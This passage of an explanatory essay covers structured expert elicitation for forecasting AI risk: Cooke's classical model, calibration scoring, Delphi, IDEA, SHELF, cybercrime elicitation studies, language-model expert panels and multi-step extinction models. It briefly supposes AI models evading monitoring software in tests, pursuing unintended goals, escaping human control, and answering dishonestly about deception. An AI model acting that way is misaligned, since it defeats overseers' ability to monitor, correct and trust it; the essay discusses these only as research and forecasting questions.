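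Smaller accidents might provide the feedback that extinction cannot. Harford considers this one of the attractions of the Automated AI Risk Outlook, whose models forecast harms of increasing severity. People can observe the smaller harms and perhaps learn something about the larger ones. At one level, the models estimate the chance that AI-related incidents cause 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage.

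Such forecasts would at least provide a record on the right subject. The panel already makes some that people can check soon. In 2025, Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI. The median expert expects $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the corresponding figures are $46 billion and $70 billion. A forecaster who gets these figures right year after year understands something about how AI affects crime.

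Getting from there to a catastrophe is much harder. Suppose that each tenfold increase in deaths makes AI accidents five times rarer. From 100 deaths to a billion is seven tenfold steps, so an accident that kills a billion people would be 5⁷, or about 78,000, times rarer than one that kills 100. If each step made accidents ten times rarer instead, it would be ten million times rarer. The two patterns differ by only a factor of two at each step, and it would take dozens of deadly accidents to tell them apart, but their estimates for the catastrophe differ by a factor of 128. Both also assume that the pattern continues far beyond anything in the records.

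There is good reason to doubt that a record of forecasting smaller AI disasters would show whom to trust about extinction. The smaller disasters that forecasters expect come mainly from faulty infrastructure and cyberattacks, while the people most worried about extinction usually have in mind an AI that deliberately takes control. We may learn very little about that risk from a thousand software errors in power stations. Financial damage is also a poor substitute for deaths as a measure, because a week-long failure of the payment system could do $100 billion of damage without hurting anyone.

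People would also react to the accidents. Some of the panel's forecasters expected warning events to prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity. A bad accident in 2028 could therefore be evidence that AI is more dangerous than people thought, but also make a catastrophe less likely. Engineers have the same problem because they repair a rocket after each failure, but they can then watch the next 40 launches to see whether the repair worked.

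Smaller harms are more useful for testing particular claims. Someone who believes that AI systems will soon try to escape human control should expect failed attempts before a successful one, and can say in advance how many they expect by a certain date. Such forecasts still need careful wording. The panel's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

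## How does Cooke's classical model test expert judgement?

A forecaster needs years to build a record in tournaments, but a government facing a restless volcano may need advice within days. In the 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, developed a faster test. An analyst asks experts questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows and they don't. The analyst then gives the most weight to the experts who judged their own uncertainty best when combining their answers to questions that nobody can answer yet. Cooke called this the *classical model*, because the analyst treats each expert as a hypothesis to test against data, as in classical statistics. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* (Colson, Megiddo and colleagues, 2019) reports that researchers had used the model more than 80 times by 2019. They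 had applied it to volcanic activity on Montserrat, for example, and to the rise in sea level from melting ice sheets.

### Seed questions and ranges

Colson and colleagues asked experts to estimate how common antibiotic resistance would be in France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom up to 2026. Alongside these target questions, they asked ten seed questions, drawn from European surveillance data, whose answers the team knew or would soon learn. They interviewed each expert separately by web conference. Each expert first practised on three training questions and explained the reasoning behind each answer.

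Seed questions should resemble the target questions, because the analyst assumes that an expert who judges one set well will judge the other well. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) repeats the advice that seed questions about future events are better than those about the past, though not always available.

Experts answer with a range instead of a single number. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes a seed question from a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, in which experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. An expert who answered "100, 250 and 500" would be giving a 5% chance that the true number is below 100, a 50% chance that it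 is below 250, and a 95% chance that it is below 500. These numbers are the expert's 5%, 50% and 95% *quantiles*. The middle one is the median, and the expert is 90% sure that the true number lies between the outer two.

The three quantiles divide the possible answers into four bins, to which the expert has given probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The true number of positive samples was 200, which falls in this expert's second bin. One question is too few to judge the expert by, but after ten or twenty the analyst can compare how often the truth fell in each bin with the probability the expert gave it.

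### The calibration score

Let *N* be the number of seed questions, *sᵢ* the share of true answers that fell in bin *i*, and *pᵢ* the share that the expert's probabilities imply. The gap between the two sets of shares is the *relative information*:

I(s; p) = Σ *sᵢ* × ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*)

This is zero if the shares match exactly, and it grows as they diverge. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, 2*N* × I(s; p) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a standard curve in statistics. (There are three degrees because the four shares must add up to 100%, so only three can vary freely.) The calibration score is the p-value:

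*C* = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2*N* × I(s; p))

In words, it is the chance that an expert whose probabilities were exactly right would do at least this badly through bad luck.

With 20 seed questions, the four bins should contain 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers. The table gives the scores of four imaginary experts.

| Expert | Below 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% quantile | 2*N* × I(s; p) | Calibration score |
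|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bruno | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20.4 | 0.00014 |
| Carla | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 4.2 | 0.24 |
| David | 0 | 4 | 13 | 3 | 9.7 | 0.02 |

Bruno's statistic is easiest to work out from the counts, by multiplying each count by the logarithm of its ratio to the expected count:

2 × [5 ln(5/1) + 5 ln(5/9) + 5 ln(5/9) + 5 ln(5/1)] ≈ 20.4

Bruno was overconfident. He gave 20 ranges and was 90% sure of each, so about two true answers should have fallen outside them, but ten did. His medians were fine, since half of the answers were above them and half below. Carla made the opposite mistake and gave ranges so wide that she never missed, which lowers her score much less than Bruno's mistake lowers his. David tends to guess too low, with 16 of the 20 answers above his medians.

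Cooke and colleagues point out that a perfectly calibrated expert would get scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, averaging 0.5, because luck decides how closely the counts match. The difference between 0.9 and 0.4 therefore means little, but the difference between 0.4 and 0.0001 means a great deal. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, concede that the chi-squared approximation is poor when there are few questions, so the score can detect only large differences between experts. The most common number of questions is ten. A perfect match would then require the truth to fall in each outer bin half a time, which is impossible, so the highest possible score is about 0.83.

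### Information, weight and the cut-off

Carla's ranges are safe but not very useful. Analysts therefore also calculate an *information score*, which is higher for narrower ranges. For each question they take an interval that covers every expert's quantiles and the true answer, and extend it by 10% at both ends. If *rₖ* is the share of that interval that an expert's bin *k* takes up, the expert's information on the question is:

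Σ *pₖ* × ln(*pₖ*/*rₖ*)

An expert's information score is the average of their scores on all the questions. Suppose the interval for the salmonella question runs from 0 to 1,000. The expert who answered 100, 250 and 500 scores 0.61 on that question. A colleague who answered 175, 250 and 375, a range half as wide, scores 1.19.

The true answer has almost no effect on this score, so anyone can raise it by naming narrow ranges. The weight prevents this from paying off. As Cooke explains in *Appendix 1. Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, an expert's weight is the product of the two scores if the calibration score reaches a cut-off α, and zero if it doesn't:

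*w* = *C* × information, if *C* ≥ α; otherwise *w* = 0

Halving every range roughly doubles the information score, but overconfidence can cut the calibration score by a factor of thousands. Even if Bruno's information score were 2, his weight would be only 0.00028. A colleague with a calibration score of 0.5 and an information score of 0.6 would have a weight of 0.30, about a thousand times as much.

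Cooke needs a cut-off to prove that experts maximise their expected weight in the long run by stating what they really believe. The proof requires the cut-off to be above zero but leaves its value open. The analyst tries each possible value, combines the remaining experts' judgements, scores the combination on the seed questions as if it were one more expert, and keeps the cut-off that gives the highest product of calibration and information. In *Response to discussants* (2008), Cooke credits the idea to Simon French and says that some practitioners, notably Willy Aspinall, prefer a cut-off low enough to give every expert some weight. With a higher cut-off, an expert with a good score may still get no weight if higher-scoring colleagues already contribute similar knowledge.

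Finally, the analyst divides the weights by their total and takes the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Averaging the distributions rather than their quantiles preserves disagreement between the experts. If one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11, averaging their quantiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which both consider very unlikely. Averaging their distributions gives a range from about 0 to 11.

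### How experts have scored

Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies carried out since 2006, in which 530 experts answered questions on 580 quantities with known values. Only 140 of the experts, or 26%, had a calibration score above 0.05, the usual threshold in statistics. The most common fault, like Bruno's, was that far too many true answers fell at the extremes of the experts' ranges or beyond them. Most panels still included one or two people who scored above 0.05, and the best score in a panel was typically at least 10,000 times the worst.

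Some of that spread could be luck. To find out how much, the team randomly reassigned each panel's answers to each question among its members, 1,000 times per study. If the experts differed only by luck, the real panel's average calibration score should be in the top 5% of the shuffled results in two or three of the 49 studies. It was in 20 of them. Experts therefore do differ in their skill at judging uncertainty, although the team estimates that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

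The ranges also led to better single estimates. The simplest way to get one number from a panel is to average the experts' medians. On the salmonella question, the 48 experts' medians averaged 533, while the median of their combined distribution was close to the true value of 200. Across all the questions, Cooke and colleagues report that the median of the combined distribution improved on the average of medians by 46% with equal weights and by 65% with performance weights.

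The benchmark's typical error was 1.46 times as large as the error with equal weights and 1.65 times as large as with performance weights, so equal weights reduced the error by 32% and performance weights by 39%. Most of the gain came from asking experts for ranges and combining them properly, which requires no testing. Performance weights then reduced the remaining error by only about 12%, and the analysts had set those weights using the same questions they used to measure the error.

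Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, explains why averages of single estimates do so badly. The errors in experts' single estimates are *fat-tailed*, meaning that enormous mistakes are common enough to dominate an average. If nine experts say 200 and a tenth misreads the units and says 20,000, the average is 2,180. Adding experts does not solve this, because a larger panel is more likely to include someone who is wildly wrong. Cooke finds that larger and more diverse panels did worse with single estimates, although they help when experts give distributions. This is a problem for simple polls of experts more than for the classical model, though it also affects anyone who runs a full elicitation and then averages only the medians. A poll that reports the median answer is less vulnerable, because one absurd reply barely moves the median.

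### Do the weights work on new questions?

An analyst who judges the combination on the same seed questions used to set the weights can overstate its performance. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how the method performs on questions that played no part in setting the weights. Researchers seldom learn the answers to the target questions, so they test this by holding back some of the seed questions when they set the weights.

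Clemen removed one seed question at a time, set the experts' weights using the others, and used the weighted combination to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke replied that this test is biased. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) illustrates his argument with a coin that lands heads and tails equally often. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%, so both deserve the same weight. Removing one tail leaves one more head than tails, which gives the expert who favours heads four times the other's weight. The combination then gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so the combination always favours the wrong result.

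In 13 studies with at least 16 seed questions each, Cooke instead split the questions in half and tested the weights set on each half against the other half. Performance weights beat equal weights in 20 of the 26 comparisons. If they were no better than equal weights, the chance of 20 or more wins would be about 1 in 200. (Cooke gives 0.0012, which is the chance of more than 20.) The evidence is a little weaker than that, because each study counts twice.

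Colson and Cooke later ran a larger test on 33 studies. They set the weights with 80% of the seed questions, tested them on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible 80/20 split. A study with ten questions has 45 such splits. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 when Cooke and colleagues added newer ones. The chance of them doing better in 42 or more by luck is about 1 in 5 million.

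Colson and Cooke also describe earlier work by Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014), who tried divisions of every size in 62 studies. Performance weights did better in 45 of them, and their median was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million predictions. Those predictions reuse a limited set of true answers, so the result in 45 of 62 studies is a better guide to the strength of the evidence. Colson and Cooke later found some errors in the code, which they describe as minor.

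All these wins are on the product of calibration and information, which is the classical model's own measure of success. In the 49 studies, performance weights had a lower average calibration score on new questions than equal weights (0.43 versus 0.54), but won because they gave much narrower ranges. Narrower ranges are worth the loss of calibration for someone choosing between two vaccines on a fixed budget, but someone designing a sea wall, who mainly needs to avoid an unpleasant surprise, could reasonably prefer equal weights.

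The advantage was also larger when the panel included a well-calibrated expert. Performance weights did 2.1 times as well as equal weights on the combined measure when the best panel member had a calibration score above 0.5, but only 1.2 times as well when nobody reached 0.5. In one study of surgical procedures in San Diego, performance weights did worse than equal weights however many questions the analysts used to set them.

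### Honest answers

Clemen also asked whether experts have an incentive to report honestly on every question, and they may not. Suppose Carla has answered 19 questions and is sure that the truth lies inside all her ranges. A well-calibrated expert would miss occasionally, so if she deliberately misses the last question by giving an absurd range, her calibration score rises from 0.24 to 0.55. Cooke's proof concerns an expert's average over many questions, so it does not rule out such tricks on a single one. But Carla would do better by narrowing all her ranges to what she really believes, because that would also raise her information score.

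Nane and Cooke defend scoring a whole set of answers at once by comparing two weather forecasters. The first is perfectly calibrated, so it rains on 45 of the 100 days given a 45% chance of rain and on 55 of the 100 given 55%. With the second, it rains on only one of the 100 days given 45% and on 99 of the 100 given 55%. The second forecaster is badly calibrated but gets a Brier score almost twice as good, which Nane and Cooke take as a reason not to judge experts by adding up Brier scores. But people want more from an expert than calibration. Someone planning a picnic would rather listen to the second forecaster, whose forecasts are nearly always on the right side of 50%.

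### How much depends on the seed questions

With so few questions, a single one can matter a lot. Cooke reports that removing one of ten seed questions often changes the combination's calibration score by a factor of two or three. Williams and colleagues asked three specialists about a new test for motor neurone disease, with ten seed questions. One specialist scored so badly that the classical model gave them no weight. Four of the questions asked for a number of people per 100,000 instead of a percentage, and this specialist's answers to those four were far from the other specialists' answers. Without those four questions, the same specialist would have had the largest weight of the three, 45%.

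Williams and colleagues also cite a calculation by the psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe that an analyst would need 1,546 judgements to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration between two experts. Defenders of the model reply that experts differ by far more than that in practice, so a rough test is enough to tell the best from the worst. This is a fair answer for the panel as a whole, but not for the exact weights. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using every possible set of 13 of those questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from zero to 100%. The team accepts that such tests validate the weighting method, not any particular set of weights.

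For the same ice sheet study, Nane and Cooke measured where each true answer fell within each expert's range. The choice of question explained 55% of the variation and the choice of expert less than 2%. A question that surprised one expert usually surprised most of the panel, and giving some members more weight than others doesn't help much when they are all wrong in the same direction.

Related seed questions can also distort the calibration scores, because the formula assumes that the questions are independent. Analysts often ask about the same quantity in several places or years. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) discusses a panel on political violence that answered 21 seed questions, eight of which asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. If that year was unusually violent everywhere, an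 expert with sensible ranges could be too low on all eight, and the formula would treat these as eight independent mistakes.

Calleo simulated perfectly calibrated experts to see how often they would score below 0.05. Between 3% and 6% did when the questions were independent, close to the expected 5%. With 100 strongly related questions, the share rose to 68%. The problem is milder in real studies, which have fewer questions. With ten questions, the share rose to at most 14%. Calleo estimates that the 18 to 21 seed questions in three real studies were equivalent to only 11 to 13 independent ones.

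The simplest correction is to use the effective number of questions in the formula. If Bruno's 20 questions had an effective number of 11, his statistic would fall from 20.4 to 11.2 and his score would rise from 0.00014 to about 0.01. He would still look overconfident, but the evidence would be much weaker. Calleo applied the same correction to 45 published studies with 453 experts, 75% of whom had scored below 0.05. If the effective number of questions in every study were half the actual number, only about 53% would have scored that low, and the finding that most experts are badly calibrated would be much less secure.

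The weights change less, because the correction usually doesn't change the ranking of experts. Halving the effective number of questions changed the top expert in only 9% of the studies. In Calleo's simulations, forecasts based on the corrected scores were no better than the original ones, and sometimes slightly worse. Nobody can tell from a single set of answers whether the experts shared a bias or the outcomes happened to surprise them all, so the size of the correction depends partly on assumption. Related questions also weaken the tests on held-back questions. If related questions end up on both sides of a random division, an expert who was lucky on one side will probably be lucky on the other. Calleo recommends keeping related questions together, which the tests by Colson and Cooke did not do.

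### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

Finding good seed questions takes time and specialist knowledge, and Hanea and Nane call the method fairly demanding in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. Many teams use other procedures, which rely more on discussion or feedback and less on scores.

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed during the Cold War, handles disagreement through repeated anonymous rounds. Experts answer a questionnaire separately, a coordinator sends them a summary of everyone's answers, and they may then revise their own. They need not meet or know who said what, so a junior researcher can contradict a famous professor without embarrassment. The answers usually move closer together, perhaps because people have learned something or because they don't like being the odd one out, and the coordinator cannot easily tell which. Standard Delphi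 does not test the experts, although Calleo mentions versions that score them on seed questions.

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert researches the question and privately gives a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess and how confident they are that the range contains the truth. The group then sees all the answers anonymously and discusses them, mainly to find out whether people have read the question differently or know of different evidence. Afterwards each expert makes a second private estimate, and the analyst combines these mathematically. Nobody has to agree, so any remaining disagreement goes into the combined answer. Testing is optional, so the analyst can either weight the experts by their results on seed questions or give everyone the same weight.

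In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts try to settle on a single distribution that the whole group accepts. They first declare their interests and evidence and make individual judgements, then meet with a facilitator to discuss how their distributions differ. Since people with opposing views may never agree, the facilitator asks what a "rational impartial observer" would think after hearing the whole discussion. An expert can then accept a compromise without giving up their own opinion. SHELF doesn't test the experts' judgement, so the result depends on the quality of the discussion and on the facilitator's ability to stop a confident speaker from dominating it.

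Williams and colleagues used the ten seed questions about motor neurone disease to compare SHELF with the classical model and with equal weighting of the specialists. SHELF did best on two of their three measures, including the logarithmic score, while the classical model's medians were closest to the truth. SHELF had one advantage, because the three specialists had already answered the questions alone and got a second attempt after seeing each other's answers. The group's distributions tended to be narrower than those from the mathematical combinations. Williams and colleagues note that this could mean the specialists had learned from each other or had become overconfident together, and ten questions are too few to decide which.

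## Can these protocols be applied to AI catastrophe?

A panel using Delphi, IDEA or SHELF could already produce a probability of extinction from AI, because these procedures can be applied to any question that experts are willing to answer. The classical model also needs suitable seed questions. Researchers have begun to use structured elicitation on questions about AI, mainly to estimate how much AI helps criminals attack computers. None of the studies described here used seed questions to weight experts or estimated the chance of extinction.

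### Seed questions for an event without precedent

The classical model scores ranges for measurable quantities, such as the number of contaminated meat samples. Extinction either happens or it doesn't, so an expert has no range to give. An analyst could ask instead how many people AI will kill by 2100, but the usual three quantiles might not reveal the probability of extinction. Suppose one expert puts that probability at 3% and another at 0.001%, a 3,000-fold difference. They could still give the same quantiles, with 100,000 deaths as the 95% quantile, because even a 3% chance of eight billion deaths fits within the 5% above it.

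Scoring yes-or-no forecasts instead, as tournaments do, would take hundreds of questions to test probabilities as low as 1%, far more than a panel usually answers. The questions would also have to resemble the target, and forecasting extinction by AI requires knowledge of machine learning, computer security, politics and whatever science covers the way people would die. Few experts know more than one or two of these fields well. An analyst could still write seed questions about parts of the problem.

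| Possible seed question | What a good answer would show | What it would leave untested |
|---|---|---|
| What share of a set of hacking problems will the next leading AI model solve? | The expert can judge how fast AI's abilities are growing | Whether those abilities cause harm outside a test |
| In a coming trial, how much will access to AI raise the share of novices who complete a hacking exercise? | The expert understands how far AI helps people do damage | Whether an AI would act against people's wishes |
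| In what share of test runs will the next model try to evade the software that monitors it? | The expert understands how AI misbehaves in tests | Whether an attempt would succeed in the real world, and whether anyone would die |

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) hope to make predictions of this sort. They want to forecast the results of *uplift studies*, which compare how people perform a task with and without AI, and to register those forecasts before the results come in. They expect this to be the least noisy available check on their estimates.

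An expert could answer all three questions well and still be badly wrong about extinction. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of long-term risks, so weights based on such questions might barely change a panel's extinction probability. Bad answers would be more informative, because if an expert's 90% ranges for next year's AI models miss the true value half the time, we have little reason to trust that expert's confidence about 2100.

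### Cybercrime as a test case

Cybercrime is an easier subject, because attacks happen all the time and some leave records. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. The team invited 20 specialists to a two-hour online workshop that followed the IDEA protocol. Seven answered every question, and the team discarded answers from two experts who had misunderstood the questions.

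The experts estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware if it had an AI model that could solve a particular problem but nothing harder. Professional forecasters had put the chance at 25% for a group without AI. The team used five problems from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking-contest tasks. The fastest human teams took seven minutes to solve the easiest of the five and five and a half hours to solve the hardest.

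The experts put the group's chance of success at 30% to 35% with the AI models of the time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest problems. They had split into two discussion groups, whose average estimates were 28% and 27% for the easiest problem, but 58% and 33% for the fourth, which had taken the fastest human team about four hours. The more worried group reasoned that many criminals have little technical skill, so an AI that could solve the fourth problem would help them a great deal. The other group thought that contest problems are neat and isolated, while real malware development is messy.

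Nobody could tell which group was right. An uplift study would have given some evidence, and an analyst could have used its results as a seed question. Murray and colleagues suggest that the greatest uncertainty may come from not knowing which measurements of AI matter in the real world, rather than from a lack of measurements. The procedure also had flaws. Some experts assumed the AI could solve each problem every time, and others assumed it could do so once. Several felt pressure to raise their estimates at each step because the problems came in order of difficulty.

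In December 2025 the organisation published a much larger exercise, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which modelled nine kinds of attack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, it multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a success does. If 100 gangs each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000, the expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises all four numbers by half, the expected damage rises about fivefold, to $101 million, because the increases multiply.

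The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on only one of the nine models, which covered ransomware attacks on small companies. That model alone required about 50 estimates from each expert over two rounds, with a discussion led by superforecasters in between. Language models simulated the experts for the other eight, and one human specialist reviewed their answers.

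The human experts disagreed much more about quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about those quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were further from the group average, as they should if they took their colleagues' views seriously. The correlation between range width and distance from the average was 0.38 on average, and varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. It measures how experts respond to disagreement, not their accuracy, and the team acknowledges that all the experts could be far from the truth.

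Some answers looked like mistakes. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value for attackers without AI, apparently having overlooked that value. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of AI ability. Seed questions might have exposed careless experts, but the team used none and weighted all the experts equally. In a companion paper, Touzet and colleagues list calibrated expert judgement among the methods the field still has to develop.

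In the models, expected damage was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine cases. It was lower in the other two, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the team's initial ones. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

In their account of the method, Murray and colleagues report that they altered three of the 12 probabilities in a model before sending it to a specialist for review, and the specialist objected to all three. This was the closest they came to testing a human expert against known answers. It shows that one reviewer was paying attention, but it is weaker evidence of accuracy, since the original values were also estimates.

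### Simulated experts

Human panels are slow and expensive, so researchers are interested in replacing them with language models. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave five copies of a language model different professional backgrounds, such as malware analyst and compliance officer. Another copy acted as mediator, summarising the panel's answers and arguments between rounds.

To check the panels, the researchers hid one AI system's score on a security benchmark and asked a panel to estimate it from the other systems' scores. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 as panellists, the correlation between estimated and true scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.98 across three benchmarks, and the average error was about five percentage points. When the researchers also hid the names of the systems and the benchmark, the correlation fell to 0.30 on one benchmark and below zero on the other two.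 The estimates had therefore relied on prior information about the systems, not just patterns in the scores.

The hidden scores worked much like seed questions, because the researchers knew the answers, the panels had to estimate them, and the subject was close to the target. But Lorenz and Fritz used them to check the method as a whole, not to weight individual panellists. The panels' ranges did worse than their single estimates, containing the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The panellists had not attached a probability to these ranges, but if we treat them as 90% ranges, the panels were overconfident, as most human experts are.

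Lorenz and Fritz also asked their panels the malware questions from SaferAI's pilot. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of the more worried human group by an average of 5 percentage points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. The less worried group may have been right, so this doesn't show that GPT-5.1's estimates were accurate.

An advantage of simulated panels is that researchers can read their reasoning and run them again. In the ransomware study, the background material stated that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that those victims pay $550,000. The question was about the amount paid, but four of the five panellists in each panel multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz spotted the ambiguity, reworded the question and ran the panels again. GPT-5.1's answers then came within 6% of the human median.

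However, five simulated experts do not provide five independent opinions. In the first round, panellists with different backgrounds but the same underlying model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while those with the same background but different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's feedback, these gaps narrowed to 0.5 and 4.4 points. Apparent consensus on a panel that runs on one model can therefore be mostly a result of the shared model.

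The simulated panels were also least reliable as a substitute for human panels in distant forecasts. Lorenz and Fritz repeated a 2019 study of melting ice sheets that had used the classical model, though they gave all experts equal weight. Under strong warming, the two language models' medians for 2300 differed by a factor of 2.6. In all three human studies they repeated, simulated and human panels agreed best near known values and diverged as the questions moved away from them. Extinction is further from known values than anything in these studies.

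Using simulated experts also risks circularity. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, points out that simulated experts are built from the same technology whose dangers they assess. As AI models become more capable, their answers may become less honest. This matters little for an estimate of ransom payments, but a great deal when the question is whether AI will deceive people, because a deceptive model would have a reason to answer no.

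### Multiplying uncertain steps

Murray and colleagues believe that their method could also cover loss of control over AI, although they have tested it only on cyberattacks. Analysts would have to break the path to extinction into steps, as nuclear engineers do with a meltdown. A simple version might have five: someone builds AI that outperforms people at almost everything; it pursues goals that its makers did not intend; nobody stops it in time; it gains control of what people need to survive; and everyone dies. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and the total is their product:

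P(extinction) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅

Suppose experts can say only that each of the five probabilities is between 30% and 90%, a factor of three. The lowest possible product is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, and the highest is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which is 3⁵ = 243 times as large. Both the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% from the 2022 tournament fall within this range, so the exercise would not have settled their disagreement.

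A factor of 243 is the worst case, because it requires all five estimates to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent and values are spread evenly across each range on a logarithmic scale, about 90% of the totals lie between 1.2% and 12%, a factor of ten. But errors about AI are unlikely to be independent, because someone who underestimates how capable AI will become will probably give too low a figure for every step that depends on its abilities.

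The steps themselves are also connected. Suppose that future AI is equally likely to be weak or strong, and that a weak system has a 10% chance of getting past each of five obstacles while a strong one has a 90% chance. The average chance at each obstacle is 50%, and multiplying five of these gives about 3%. The true chance of getting past all five is:

0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30%

The simple multiplication is wrong by almost a factor of ten because success at the first obstacle is evidence that the system is strong, which raises the chance of success at the second from 50% to 82%. Experts can avoid the error if they imagine at each step that all the earlier ones have happened, but this is hard to do five times in a row. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models of AI risk treat their parameters as independent. The number of pairs that might be connected grows from ten with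 five parameters to 45 with ten.

Missing routes make the total too low as well. If analysts calculate a 3% risk for one route to extinction but overlook two independent routes with a 2% risk each, the real total is 1 − 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 6.8%. Risk models can include a *leak* term, an allowance for causes that nobody has listed, but Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. WASH-1400 also omitted some routes to a reactor accident. Participants in the 2026 workshop suggested that, because of such omissions, many current AI risk models may in effect give lower bounds. This holds only if the estimates for the included routes are not too high.

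Splitting the steps more finely doesn't necessarily help. Narrow steps may be easier for experts to estimate and may match tests of AI more closely. But an expert who is asked whether a spy agency will get into a network can allow for methods that nobody has described. If the analyst splits that step into a list of methods, the estimate covers only the methods listed.

Nuclear engineers can divide a reactor into pumps and valves with known failure rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains that modern AI can't be divided into such parts, and that it may fail in ways its designers never considered. The paper recommends placing risks in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of calculating a precise probability. The five-step example would then cover three bands: below 1%, from 1% to 10%, and above 10%. This answer is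 less precise than 4%, but it shows how little the experts knew.

### Should only the steps have numbers?

Researchers can measure some of these steps, at least partly. They can track how fast AI is improving and test how often current models pursue goals that nobody gave them. If they could establish two of the five probabilities exactly, and the other three stayed as uncertain as before, the worst-case uncertainty in the total would fall from a factor of 243 to a factor of 27.

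Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues that only the testable parts of p(doom) should be given numbers. It calls these *proximate* estimates, such as the conditions under which AI models deceive people and how often current methods for controlling them fail. The probability of extinction is the *ultimate* estimate. During the Covid pandemic, scientists put hospital data into models whose predictions they could check against deaths, but no tested model connects experiments on AI to human extinction. A forecaster can therefore replace one story about how AI kills everyone with another and raise the estimate from 5% to 7.5% without any evidence contradicting either figure.

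The essay recommends that safety researchers make claims that experiments could refute. It also points out that governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on how likely the next one is. They can fund several approaches, set limits on observable harms and start with cheap measures that are easy to reverse.

This is good advice for researchers, but governments still have to judge the ultimate risk. Suppose a regulator bans any AI model that deceives its testers in more than 1% of trials. The choice of 1% over 10% depends on what the regulator thinks deception could lead to. If the regulator doesn't write down the steps from deception to catastrophe, its assumptions about them stay hidden. The Cosmos Institute essay concedes that individual findings about deception don't show how much to spend on AI safety compared with pandemics.

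Writing down the steps can also show where people disagree. The two groups in SaferAI's pilot discovered that they differed over whether contest problems resemble real malware development, a question researchers can investigate. Two people who give only "10%" and "0.1%" have no such question to start from. Researchers can also check a model's predictions against records. Murray and colleagues write that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears in the records, that would be significant evidence against the model. For extinction, though, such checks would reach only the early steps, so the total would still depend mostly on untested guesses.

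Jackson and colleagues regard validation as one of the least developed parts of the field. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but there are no records of AI catastrophes, and the models are meant to help prevent one. Researchers could use trials to check individual steps, or vary each assumption to see which ones change the result most, but neither method would show that the overall estimate is right. Loss of control is especially difficult because it has no standard catalogue of steps like the one cybersecurity specialists share for attacks. Most models also describe a fixed situation, while real attackers and defenders keep responding to each other.

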